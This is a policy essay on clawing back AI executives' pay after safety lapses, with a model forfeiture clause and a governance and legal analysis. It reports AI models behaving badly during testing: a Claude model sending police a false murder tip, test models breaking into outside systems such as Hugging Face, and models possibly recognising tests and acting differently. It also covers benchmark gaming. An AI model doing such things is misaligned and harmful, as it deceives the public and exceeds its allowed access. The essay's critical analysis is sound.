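Copying Rule 10D-1's no-fault approach would be a mistake for risk reports, because nobody can reliably force an AI company to correct one. Listed companies need independent auditors to sign off their accounts, but Anthropic could have blocked publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of its August report. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR had better terms for its November work, including the right to disclose that redactions had happened. But a company whose executives lost pay after every correction might give its next reviewers less access.

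It might also publish less. Mowshowitz credits the company in *Anthropic Risk Report* with revealing a lot of alarming information that it had no duty to disclose. A company could have left out a mistake like the classifier gap. Executives should therefore lose no pay for an honest error that the company finds and promptly corrects, but should lose some for an error that an outsider exposes.

The amount to recover is harder to calculate for a safety event than for an accounting error, where the company recalculates the bonus from the corrected figures. Recalculation works for a safety event only if the pay depends on a release. Suppose an executive receives $3 million for releasing a model by 30 June, and a corrected report shows that the model needed a safeguard that took until September to build. She would not have earned the award, so she returns all of it. For RSUs that vest over time,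 there is nothing to recalculate, so the contract has to set the percentage to be forfeited in advance.

### When the company writes its own yardstick

California and New York both penalise large developers that fail to comply with their own safety frameworks. The statutes list ten topics that a framework must cover, including cybersecurity, internal use of models and incident response, but the company decides what to promise on each. It may also change its promises, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

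Suppose a framework requires outside testing before every release. On 1 March, executives limit the requirement to "major" releases. On 10 March they release a model without outside testing, and on 30 March they publish the new wording. They have complied with both the framework and the publication deadline, but the public learns of the change 20 days after the release.

Companies have sometimes changed their safety rules close to a decision. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the kinds of insider theft that the model's security standard had to protect against. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated AI research between its February and August risk reports, so whether it had crossed the threshold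 could depend on which version applied. Each change may have had good reasons, since frameworks should improve as companies learn more. But executives should not be able to escape forfeiture by loosening a rule shortly before they would have broken it.

A simple remedy is to apply stricter rules immediately but delay weaker ones. If a weaker rule took effect for pay purposes 90 days after publication, the old rule would still have applied on 10 March, and the executives in the example would have broken it. An independent panel could approve urgent changes sooner.

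The remedy does not help with vague wording, and tying pay to the framework would encourage more of it. A lawyer protecting executives' bonuses would replace "will test" with "will test where appropriate". In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that under the framework this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and called the wording ambiguous. To avoid such disputes, the award agreement could list a few specific promises, such as completing named tests before release, instead of relying on the whole framework.

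### Why benchmark scores make poor triggers

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, look attractive as forfeiture triggers because they produce numbers quickly. A board could cancel pay if the results showed that a model refused too few dangerous requests or had become too capable.

A company can often pass a safety test by repeating it. Suppose a model must refuse at least 475 of 500 dangerous requests, or 95 percent, and its true refusal rate is 94 percent. The model should fail, but it will pass by luck about one time in five. If the company runs the test five times with fresh requests and reports the best result, its chance of passing at least once rises to about two in three. The company could also train the model on requests similar to those in the test without making it safer elsewhere.

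Tests of dangerous abilities have the opposite problem. An executive who loses pay when a model scores high has a reason to test it badly, for instance by giving it too little time or poor tools. The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In the limitations of its August report, Anthropic includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

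The best public estimate of Anthropic's acceleration varies widely with the method used. METR's main analysis used a composite of many benchmarks and found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Brinsa reports a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and rose when recent internal models were added. If executives forfeited pay at a factor of 2, whether they lost millions of dollars could depend on which models and assumptions were used.

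Tests can also become less useful as models improve. The best task-based tests in Anthropic's August report had saturated, meaning that its models scored too near the top for the results to distinguish between them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A test chosen today may no longer be informative by the time a four-year award vests.

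A forfeiture rule can still use benchmarks, by requiring the company to run them and report the results honestly. Failing to run a promised test could trigger forfeiture, but a bad score should not, because it is information executives should want to have.

### A model clause

The clause below combines the four more workable triggers. "Award" means the executive's unvested pay, vested pay that remains subject to clawback, and any proceeds from share sales held in escrow. "Panel" means people independent of management.

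> The Panel may reduce or recover the Award if it finds that the Executive caused, approved or negligently failed to prevent any of these events: (a) the Company published a safety report with an error or omission that existed at the time, and correcting it would have changed a risk rating, a finding on a danger threshold, a required safeguard or a release decision; (b) the Company missed a legal deadline for a safety or incident report, took more than 72 hours to notify outsiders after learning that its model had interfered with their systems or records, or took more than 30 days to review the logs of a test with live internet access; (c) the Company released, tested or used a model without a test, safeguard or approval that its Safety Framework required; or (d) a court or regulator finally determined that the Company broke an AI safety law. The Panel need not find that the event caused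 injury or financial loss. A change that weakens the Framework takes effect under this clause 90 days after publication, unless the Panel approves an earlier date. The Panel may take up to 50 percent of the Award. The limit is 15 percent if the Company disclosed the event before any outsider raised it and the Executive did not act knowingly, and 100 percent if the Executive knowingly concealed the event. The Panel may not take any of the Award because someone reported a concern in good faith, because the Company promptly corrected an honest error, or because new evidence overturned a judgement that was reasonable at the time. The Panel must open its investigation within four years of the event and decide within one further year.

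The 15 percent limit comes from comparing what an executive would lose by reporting a lapse with what they could expect to lose by hiding it. If an executive has 100 at risk and a hidden lapse has a one-in-five chance of being discovered, hiding it loses them 20 on average. They must lose less than that by reporting, or executives who care only about money will stay silent.

The discount excludes deliberate breaches, because otherwise an executive could plan to break a rule, profit from it and lose little by confessing. But this means that someone who has broken a rule on purpose faces a loss of up to 50 for confessing and an average loss of 20 for hiding it. No set of percentages fixes this while detection is so unlikely. Whistleblowers can make detection more likely, and SB 53 already bars retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers and requires large developers to provide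 an anonymous internal reporting channel.

### Testing the clause on real events

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder, claiming to remember someone near the scene. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator.

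Anthropic found Claude's false tip in its own logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police first heard about it on Wednesday 7 October, before the company disclosed it publicly. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to notify police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

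Neither state's definition covers the event, because nobody was killed or injured and the model misled the police rather than its developer. Even if California's definition had covered it, a nine-day delay would have met the state's 15-day deadline. The model clause would apply twice, because Anthropic took more than 30 days to review the logs and more than 72 hours to notify the police. The executives in charge of the testing programme and its monitoring should forfeit a small amount. Because Anthropic disclosed the event itself, the limit would be 15 percent unless someone had acted knowingly.

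The same clause would cover the intrusions by Anthropic's models, which Anthropic found after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the intrusions by reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. If any affected run was more than 30 days old when Anthropic found the intrusions, the late-review trigger would apply to whoever supervised the partner.

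OpenAI's test involved reduced safeguards, so forfeiture would depend mainly on whether its framework required better containment. If it did, the executive who approved the test could lose up to half of the award, or 15 percent if OpenAI disclosed the breach first and the executive had not acted knowingly. If it did not, nobody would lose anything for the intrusion itself, which is a serious gap in a clause that relies on the company's own promises. In September, OpenAI disclosed six other cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. Under the clause, executives would rightly lose no pay for such disclosures alone.

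The clearest test case for Google is the delayed model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish the card, which summarizes the model's safety testing, until about three weeks later. The company had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models. Google called the release experimental and said that it had tested the model for safety. No law set a deadline at the time, but SB 53 now requires the report by the time of release, unless the developer shares the model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it. Google might rely on that exception for an "experimental" model, but the argument is weak if millions of people can use it for ordinary work.

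| Event | Reportable in California or New York? | Trigger in the model clause | Whose pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip, Anthropic, 2026 | No | Late reporting, twice | Heads of testing and monitoring |
| Test intrusions, Anthropic, 2026 | Not on the reported facts | Late reporting, if the logs were over 30 days old | Executive supervising the testing partner |
| Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI, 2026 | Not on the reported facts | Framework breach, if the framework required better containment | Executive who approved the test |
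| GPT-5.3-Codex release, OpenAI, 2026 | No | Framework breach, if the Panel accepted the watchdog's reading | Executive who approved the release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro release, Google, 2025 | No | Late reporting, if today's law had applied | Executive who approved the release |
| August risk report, Anthropic, 2026 | No | Wrong safety report, if the Panel found the omission material | Executive who approved the public wording |

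None of the six events clearly meets either state's definition of a critical safety incident, so a clause that borrowed either definition would probably not have applied to any of them. The model clause could apply to all six, but only the false police tip is a clear case on the published facts. Whether the clause applies to the other five depends on internal records, on how someone reads a framework, or on a law that came later.

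## Who decides on forfeiture and whom it reaches

Under the model clause, a panel independent of management decides whether pay is forfeited. Independent members are hard to find at a company whose founders choose some or all of the directors.

### From the first report to the cut in pay

Suppose an engineer learns that her company released a model without running a test its safety framework required. The stages below would take eleven and a half months, just within the year the clause allows.

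| Stage | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Report and freeze | The engineer tells the lead independent director, who opens a case and freezes the awards of the executives concerned | 2 weeks |
| Investigation | Outside lawyers and a technical assessor read the logs and interview staff | 5 months |
| Reply | The executives see the evidence and answer it | 1 month |
| Recommendation | The investigators report who was responsible and propose a percentage | 1 month |
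| Decision | The panel sets the cut and publishes its reasons | 2 months |
| Appeal | An arbitrator reviews the decision | 2 months |

A forfeiture case is most likely to be dropped at the start. If the complaint goes to a company lawyer who reports to the chief executive, the lawyer can dismiss it as a misunderstanding before any director hears of it. The award agreement should therefore require the lead independent director to open a case after certain events, such as an incident report to a state, an adverse finding by the external auditor or a written complaint from safety staff. The director could close a baseless case within days, but would have to record why.

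Investigators should propose a forfeiture but leave the decision to others, because people who have spent months building a case find it hard to admit that the evidence is weak. The process also needs a technical assessor, because lawyers can't easily judge how much risk a missing safety test created.

An appeal should cover only whether the panel followed its procedure and whether the evidence could support its finding, because an arbitrator who reheard the whole case would let a rich executive delay it for years. Executives who lose money tend to appeal, but usually nobody does when a panel lets a colleague off. Some other body, such as Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation, should therefore be able to send a lenient decision back to the panel once.

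### When the founders control the votes

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own the Founder LLC, which holds a single special share. According to Anthropic's prospectus, that share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that new stock cannot dilute it. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. When most of them agree, outside investors cannot outvote them, so a revolt like the one over Rio Tinto's pay report would fail.

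The board is less dependent on the founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors, and only the trust can remove them. The founders' share decides who fills the other three seats, two of which belong to Dario and Daniela Amodei. In a case against Dario Amodei, both siblings would have to stand aside, which would leave five directors if every seat were filled, four of them chosen by the trust. On paper, Anthropic's board is better placed to punish its founders than the boards of most founder-led companies.

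The trust's independence has limits. The founders helped select the first trustees, and the law professor Kevin Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Under the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). The trustees could replace directors who refused to cut a founder's pay, but they could not make the cut themselves. The founders and employees together also appear able to overrule the trust (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), which would matter if a forfeiture case turned into a fight over control.

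A vacant seat could also change the result. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that, before the listing, Anthropic's chief executive could break a tied board vote and one of the trust's four seats was vacant. A forfeiture rule should bar the chief executive from breaking ties in any case about the chief executive or a relative.

### What "controlled company" means for the pay committee

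Nasdaq normally requires a listed company's pay committee to have at least two members, all independent directors. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one person, group or organisation holds more than half of the votes for electing directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq's rules would therefore allow Anthropic to put a founder on its pay committee, or to have no such committee. The SEC's clawback rule still applies to controlled companies in full.

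Anthropic already uses the exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating and governance committee. News reports on the prospectus mention no similar step for the pay committee. But at many companies the nominating committee recommends who sits on the board's other committees, so Amodei may help choose the people who would judge her. Anthropic could fix this by promising in the award agreements that only directors elected by the trust will decide forfeiture cases.

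The board already has a suitable group in its safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both. Neither is an AI specialist, so they would depend heavily on a technical assessor.

Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone. Those terms would protect a panel from angry investors after it cut a popular executive's pay, but would also protect directors who refused to act.

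Founders might feel removal from the Founder LLC more than malus, because the penalty would not shrink as their wealth grew. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, lists the ways a founder can lose their place in the LLC, including selling too many shares or removal for "cause". If "cause" covered a serious and deliberate breach of the safety framework, a founder who committed one could lose a seventh of the controlling vote. The founders would have to agree to this rule, and someone outside their group would have to determine whether a breach met that standard.

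### OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX

OpenAI has strong formal controls over its management. The OpenAI Foundation can remove any director of the company, and an agreement with California's attorney general gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee power to halt a model's release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. But many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board, and most of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that in the directors' position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

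The agreement may also be less permanent than it looks. If the structure got in the way of a listing, an observer quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement.

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after staff revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Altman had no controlling block of votes, so a leader can defeat a board without one. Forfeiture is milder than dismissal, and staff are less likely to threaten to resign over a colleague's bonus. A board afraid to fire its chief executive again might still be willing to cut his pay, although Altman has had little pay that the company could cut.

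Meta and SpaceX have no trust or foundation to choose directors. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes through shares that carry ten votes each, and SpaceX's listing left Elon Musk in control of its board. A director who voted to withhold or take back either man's pay could lose the seat at the next election. For years, Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims over the issue. Because the company is paying, most of the cost falls on investors who never had enough votes to change its policy.

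| Company | Who chooses the directors | Could the chief executive unseat directors who cut his pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects four, and the founders' share decides the other three | Not the trust's four |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Not by voting |
| Meta | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding most votes | Yes |
| SpaceX | Shareholders, with Musk in control | Yes |
| Alphabet | Shareholders, with two founders holding about half the votes | No |
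| Microsoft | Shareholders, with no controlling holder | No |

Alphabet and Microsoft could rely on an ordinary pay committee more safely than the other companies, because neither Sundar Pichai nor Satya Nadella controls the shareholder vote. Their committees may still be too friendly to management.

### Four possible deciders

A pay committee has the legal authority to decide on forfeiture and knows the terms of every award. Boards of listed companies must already apply the clawback the SEC requires, so a safety rule would need few new procedures. But the committee's members approved the awards, rarely know much about AI, and have a reason to avoid a public finding that could depress the share price. They also tend to rely on management's account, as Microsoft's directors did when they scored Nadella on security.

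A safety committee or trust that holds no shares in the company has less reason to protect the share price. Its members have usually followed the safety debates that led up to a release, but that familiarity can also compromise them. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed a release and let it go ahead, a finding against the executive who approved it would also be a criticism of the committee. Anyone who had a chance to stop the release should therefore take no part in the forfeiture decision. Anthropic's safety committee has only two members, so this rule could leave it with no one to decide.

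Outside assessors can examine evidence that directors would not understand, and they care more about their reputation for accuracy than about one company's share price. But the company usually hires them and controls what they see, and an assessor who hopes to be rehired may soften a finding. The company should appoint an assessor for a fixed term, let only the independent directors end the contract, and guarantee access to unredacted records during a forfeiture case.

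A regulator could demand documents and apply the same standard to every developer. It could also stop a rival from reimbursing an executive who had forfeited pay, which no single company can do. The political danger is that an official who can both block a company's model and take its executives' pay has considerable power over any of them who criticise the government. Using that power would need a judge's approval, and cases would probably take longer than a company's own process.

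At most companies, the best arrangement is for an outside assessor to establish the facts and propose a forfeiture, and for directors whom the executive cannot remove to decide the amount. The pay committee should then carry out the decision without reopening the case. If the directors choose less than the assessor proposed, they should have to publish their reasons, so that a timid board cannot quietly do nothing. Meta and SpaceX have no directors whom their founders cannot remove, so their award agreements would need to give the decision to an outside arbitrator.

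### What pending laws would do

None of the published summaries of the main federal AI bills mentions executive pay, and they would be unlikely to omit a serious pay rule. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three leading proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would check the models | How it could help a forfeiture panel |
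|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | Supplies outside findings |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations, with government approval needed for release | Supplies outside findings and a clear breach if a company releases without approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Supplies findings from people whom the company does not pay |

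The SAFE AI Act would help most, because its evaluators would test models before the company used them even internally, and could see a skipped test as it happened. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. But most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, and it has one Republican backer so far.

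The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, included independent audits, incident reporting and risk-management frameworks, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Those duties fall on developers rather than their executives. A separate Senate bill proposed by Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy comes closer to personal responsibility. It would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). A fine under such a law could trigger forfeiture, but only if the company's award agreements provided for it.

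The state laws take an approach similar to that of the first FRONTIER Act. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises the statutes in California, New York and Illinois as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Each company still decides whether to tie pay to compliance with them.

### The bills on failed banks

Banking law offers a model for a regulator with power over pay. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can recover two years of pay from senior executives and directors who were substantially responsible for the failure of a large financial company. In cases of fraud, the two-year limit does not apply. Under its rule, the FDIC presumes that the chair, the chief executive and the finance chief were responsible unless they prove that they took proper care. The FDIC has this power only when the government winds up a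 company under a special procedure, which it did not use for Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023.

Senators proposed two bills that year to close the gap. The Failed Bank Executives Clawback Act, whose sponsors included Elizabeth Warren and Hawley, would have required the FDIC to take back some or all of the pay executives received in the five years before a bank failed. The RECOUP Act, by Sherrod Brown and Tim Scott, would have allowed the FDIC to recover two years of pay from the executives responsible. The Senate Banking Committee approved the RECOUP Act 21 to 2, but neither bill became law in that Congress.

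A similar law for AI companies could keep the presumption that top executives are responsible, because outsiders rarely have the emails that would prove who knew what. But it would need a different trigger, because a bank's failure is public and beyond dispute, while an AI company can break its safety framework and keep growing. The law would have to name a breach that a regulator could verify, such as releasing a model without a required approval. It should require the regulator to open a case, as the Warren bill would have required the FDIC to act, but let a judge decide how much pay an executive loses.

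### Whose pay to cut

A rule can penalise only the people at fault, everyone responsible for the area where the lapse happened, or the whole leadership. Suppose five leaders each have $10 million at risk when their company releases a model without a required test.

| Leader | Part in the lapse | Only those at fault | Everyone responsible for the area | Whole leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of product | Pressed to skip the test | $5 million | $5 million | $2 million |
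| Chief executive | Approved the release, knowing the test was missing | $3 million | $3 million | $2 million |
| Head of research | Knew nothing, but managed the testers | $0 | $1 million | $2 million |
| Head of safety | Objected in writing, but could not stop the release | $0 | $1 million | $2 million |
| Finance chief | None | $0 | $0 | $2 million |
| Total | | $8 million | $10 million | $10 million |

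Penalising only those at fault is the fairest rule if the panel can find out what happened. But it teaches executives to avoid learning about problems. A chief executive who never asks whether the tests are complete leaves no email proving he knew they weren't. The UK bank rules counter this by making banks consider seniority as well as direct involvement.

Basing forfeiture on responsibility for an area discourages deliberate ignorance, because the head of research loses money if she doesn't check, but it also punishes some people who did their jobs properly. A presumption like the FDIC's is a reasonable compromise. Under it, the head of research would lose $1 million unless she showed that she had a working system for tracking tests and that someone had deceived her.

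The whole-leadership rule is the simplest, but it is also the most lenient toward the worst offender. The head of product loses $2 million instead of $5 million, while the finance chief loses money over a decision he had no part in. Like Dudley's bond pool, the rule also gives all five leaders a reason to keep quiet after a breach. A small shared cut could still be useful if the leaders had jointly set an impossible launch date, but the panel should waive it for anyone who reported the breach.

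Under any of these rules, the company has to record in advance who can approve or stop a release. OpenAI's safety framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or someone he designates, after advice from an internal safety group. Frazier found no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that such decisions go to the board. An award agreement should name the approver for each model, because after a lapse several executives may say they only gave advice.

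The head of safety in the table should lose nothing. She had no power to stop the release, so the threat of a penalty could not have prevented it. The threat could have discouraged her from reporting the release, since a finding would have cost her $1 million. Penalizing her would also give the chief executive someone else to blame and make good candidates reluctant to take the job.

The safety lead's protection should cover only what she could not control. If she hid a bad result or certified a test that nobody ran, she should lose pay like anyone else. If the company gave her a veto and she chose not to use it, she should share the loss with the chief executive. Some safety leads might then refuse a veto to protect their pay. The company could address this by paying them mostly in fixed cash and limiting their loss to cases where they knew of the breach and let the release go ahead.

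## Recovering money that has already been paid

Once a panel has decided that a head of product should forfeit $5 million, the company has to collect it. If the money is in unvested RSUs, the company cancels them, and she has to sue if she disagrees. If she has already been paid, the company must sue or negotiate to get the money back.

Suppose the company has a 60 percent chance of winning in court, and each side would spend $1 million on lawyers. A lawsuit to recover the $5 million is worth $2 million to the company on average, so the board has good reason to settle for about half of what she owes. If the company has cancelled RSUs instead, she is the one who has to sue. Her lawsuit is worth only $1 million to her on average, so the company could settle for about that much and keep about $4 million. By the time of a clawback, she may also have given the money away or moved abroad.

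### A California executive at a Delaware company

Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet are Delaware corporations with headquarters in California, so the laws of both states matter. A company generally can't recover pay unless the award agreement has a clause allowing it. Without such a clause or a statute that orders recovery, the company would have to prove something like fraud or a breach of the executive's duties as an officer.

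Delaware courts are fairly willing to enforce such clauses. In *LKQ v. Rutledge* (2024), the state's Supreme Court considered RSU agreements under which a manager had to give back his gains if he joined a competitor. It held that courts should generally enforce such terms as written, without asking whether they are reasonable.

California law is less favorable to employers. The state's Labor Code forbids an employer to take back wages it has paid, and employees cannot sign that protection away. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), a broker resigned before his restricted stock vested, and California's Supreme Court allowed the bank to keep the stock because he had not met the condition for earning it. That reasoning supports malus, but clawback is riskier because an executive whose shares have vested has normally met every condition for earning them. The agreement could say that she does not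 finally earn the award until the clawback period ends. California courts accept similar terms for advances on sales commissions, but it is uncertain whether they would accept them for shares that vested years ago.

A company could try to avoid the problem by choosing Delaware law in the agreement. California lets employees who mainly live and work there cancel such a choice unless their own lawyer helped negotiate it. RSU agreements are usually not negotiated, so the company would have to negotiate its leaders' agreements with their lawyers. Since January 2026, California has also banned most new contract terms that make workers pay their employer when they leave. A clawback after a safety finding should be outside that ban, but one triggered by resignation might not be.

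Existing awards are harder to change than new ones because equity plans usually require the holder's consent to any amendment that makes an award materially worse. Regulators can override this requirement, as the SEC did with its clawback rule. The Daily Journal explains that the rule can apply to awards a company granted before it had a clawback policy. A company acting alone can only bargain, for example by making this year's award conditional on the executive accepting new terms for earlier unvested awards.

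### Tax and time limits

Suppose $5 million of RSUs vest and the executive pays half of it in tax. Three years later the company demands the full $5 million back. Section 1341 of the US tax code can give her credit for the earlier tax, but only if it turns out that she had no right to the money when she received it. A bonus based on wrong accounts meets that condition. If the clawback follows a safety finding, the tax authorities could argue that she was entitled to the shares when they vested and lost that right later. Employees generally cannot deduct such a repayment any other way, so she could end up $2.5 million worse off than if she had never received the award.

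Rule 10D-1 requires companies to recover the pre-tax amount anyway, but a voluntary policy can be fairer. The company could collect $2.5 million and require her to claim any available tax relief and pay it to the company. The agreement could also provide that a breach before vesting means she never became entitled to the shares, which might improve her claim for relief.

The company also has to sue in time, usually within three years for a written contract in Delaware and four in California. Delaware lets the parties to a contract worth at least $100,000 choose a longer period, up to 20 years. The agreement should state when the period starts. Otherwise the executive could argue that it began with the safety lapse, which may go undiscovered for years, rather than when she refused to repay the money.

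### The UK rules

English law matters here because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. English courts refuse to enforce penalty clauses. Under the UK Supreme Court's test in *Cavendish v. Makdessi* (2015), a clause is a penalty if it applies when someone breaks the contract and costs them far more than the other side's legitimate interests can justify. Malus is fairly safe from this rule if the contract presents good conduct as a condition of receiving the award. A clawback of 100 percent for any breach, however small, would be easier to challenge than one that increases with the seriousness of the breach.

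The High Court upheld a clawback in *Steel v. Spencer Road* (2023), where a recruiter had to return a £187,500 bonus because he resigned within three months of receiving it. Employers need written consent to deduct money from wages, and they must get it before the event that leads to the deduction. They must use any discretion rationally and in good faith. The tax position is better than in the United States, because a tribunal held in 2014 that an employee who repaid part of a signing bonus could treat the repayment as negative earnings.

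### Whether an executive could insure the loss

Rule 10D-1 forbids a company from reimbursing an executive for pay it recovers under the rule. The company also cannot pay for insurance against the loss, though executives may buy a policy with their own money.

Those bans do not apply to a voluntary safety clawback, so a company could in principle protect its executives from its own clawback. Delaware lets corporations buy insurance for their officers even against liabilities the corporation could not cover. Ordinary directors' and officers' insurance often pays legal costs. It would probably not reimburse an executive for the returned pay, because many policies exclude claims by a company against its own leaders and some courts do not treat returning money as an insurable loss. A specialist policy might cover a negligent lapse, but California bars insurance for wilful acts, so hiding a failed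 test should be uninsurable there.

More simply, a friendly board can give the executive a larger award the following year. An executive might even demand compensation, because California requires employers to reimburse staff for losses directly caused by their work, though it is unclear whether that law would apply to a clawback. A safety policy should therefore ban company-paid insurance, reimbursement and replacement awards, and require executives to promise not to insure themselves against clawback.

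### What banks cancelled and what they got back

Banks have announced large forfeitures after scandals, but most of the money in the best-documented cases had never reached the executives.

| Case | Total announced | Withheld or cancelled | Recovered after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, 2012 | Over $100 million | No split published | No split published |
| Wells Fargo, 2016 and 2017 | $182.8 million | About $139 million | $28 million, plus up to $15.5 million |
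| Goldman Sachs, 2020 | $174 million | At least $31 million | No full figure published |
| Barclays (Jes Staley), 2023 | £17.8 million | £17.8 million | None |
| Credit Suisse, 2023 | CHF 62 million | CHF 62 million | None |

JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades by its London office. It cancelled awards or demanded repayment from the people responsible, worth up to about two years' pay each. Ina Drew, who ran the division, volunteered to give up her share. The board also halved chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay for 2012 to $11.5 million, but it did so by making a smaller new award rather than recovering past pay.

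At Wells Fargo, staff under pressure to meet sales targets had opened as many as 2.1 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. Wells Fargo (2017) described its response as among the largest pay actions in corporate history. A court filing, *Forfeiture and/or Return of Executive Compensation* (2019), lists most of the later steps, which makes it possible to separate cancelled pay from returned pay:

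| Wells Fargo's action | Amount | Had the bank already delivered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled unvested awards of chief executive John Stumpf and retail head Carrie Tolstedt | $60 million | No |
| Cancelled Tolstedt's stock options | $47 million | Vested, but she had not exercised them |
| Cut bonuses and share payouts of eight serving executives | $32 million | No |
| Demanded pay and stock from four dismissed managers | $15.5 million | Unclear |
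| Recovered the value of shares Stumpf received in March 2016 | $28 million | Yes |

The bank's chairman said it could "capture" even the last $28 million from a retirement plan that had not yet paid out, so Stumpf did not have to write a cheque, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. Clawback can therefore be almost as easy as malus when a company still owes the executive other money. Fox Business also reports that the sales abuses began to escalate as far back as 2002, so these actions did not touch many years of executives' pay.

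Neither federal clawback provision applied, because Wells Fargo did not restate its accounts. The D&O Diary (2017) explains that the bank could still recover pay because it had adopted a broader policy in 2013 under pressure from New York City's pension funds, three years before the scandal became public. Shareholders at an AI company could ask for a similar policy before a serious accident, though a founder with a majority of the votes could refuse.

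Goldman's forfeitures came seven to eight years after the deals that led to them. The bank had raised $6.5 billion in 2012 and 2013 for 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund from which officials and their associates stole billions. When it settled criminal charges in October 2020, it cut that year's pay for four of its leaders by $31 million in total. Most of the remaining forfeitures were to come from former executives and employees, through cancelled awards and repayments. Gary Cohn, the bank's former president, had little left to cancel because Goldman had paid out his awards early when he joined the White House in 2017. He reportedly agreed to give money to charity instead.

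Barclays had a much easier task with Jes Staley, its former chief executive, because it had frozen his unvested awards after he left in 2021. In October 2023, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority decided to fine and ban him for recklessly approving a letter that misled the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Barclays announced the same day that he would lose £17.8 million in bonuses and share awards, but it did not reclaim pay he had already received. A tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025 and set the fine at £1.1 million.

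Some of the biggest forfeitures were settlements. The D&O Diary notes that William McGuire of UnitedHealth gave up options and other benefits worth over $600 million to settle a lawsuit about backdated options. *Former UBS managers hand back bonuses* reports that former managers waived or repaid SFr70 million after the bank's heavy losses in the financial crisis, including SFr12 million that one of them declined to collect.

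### Credit Suisse's three years in court

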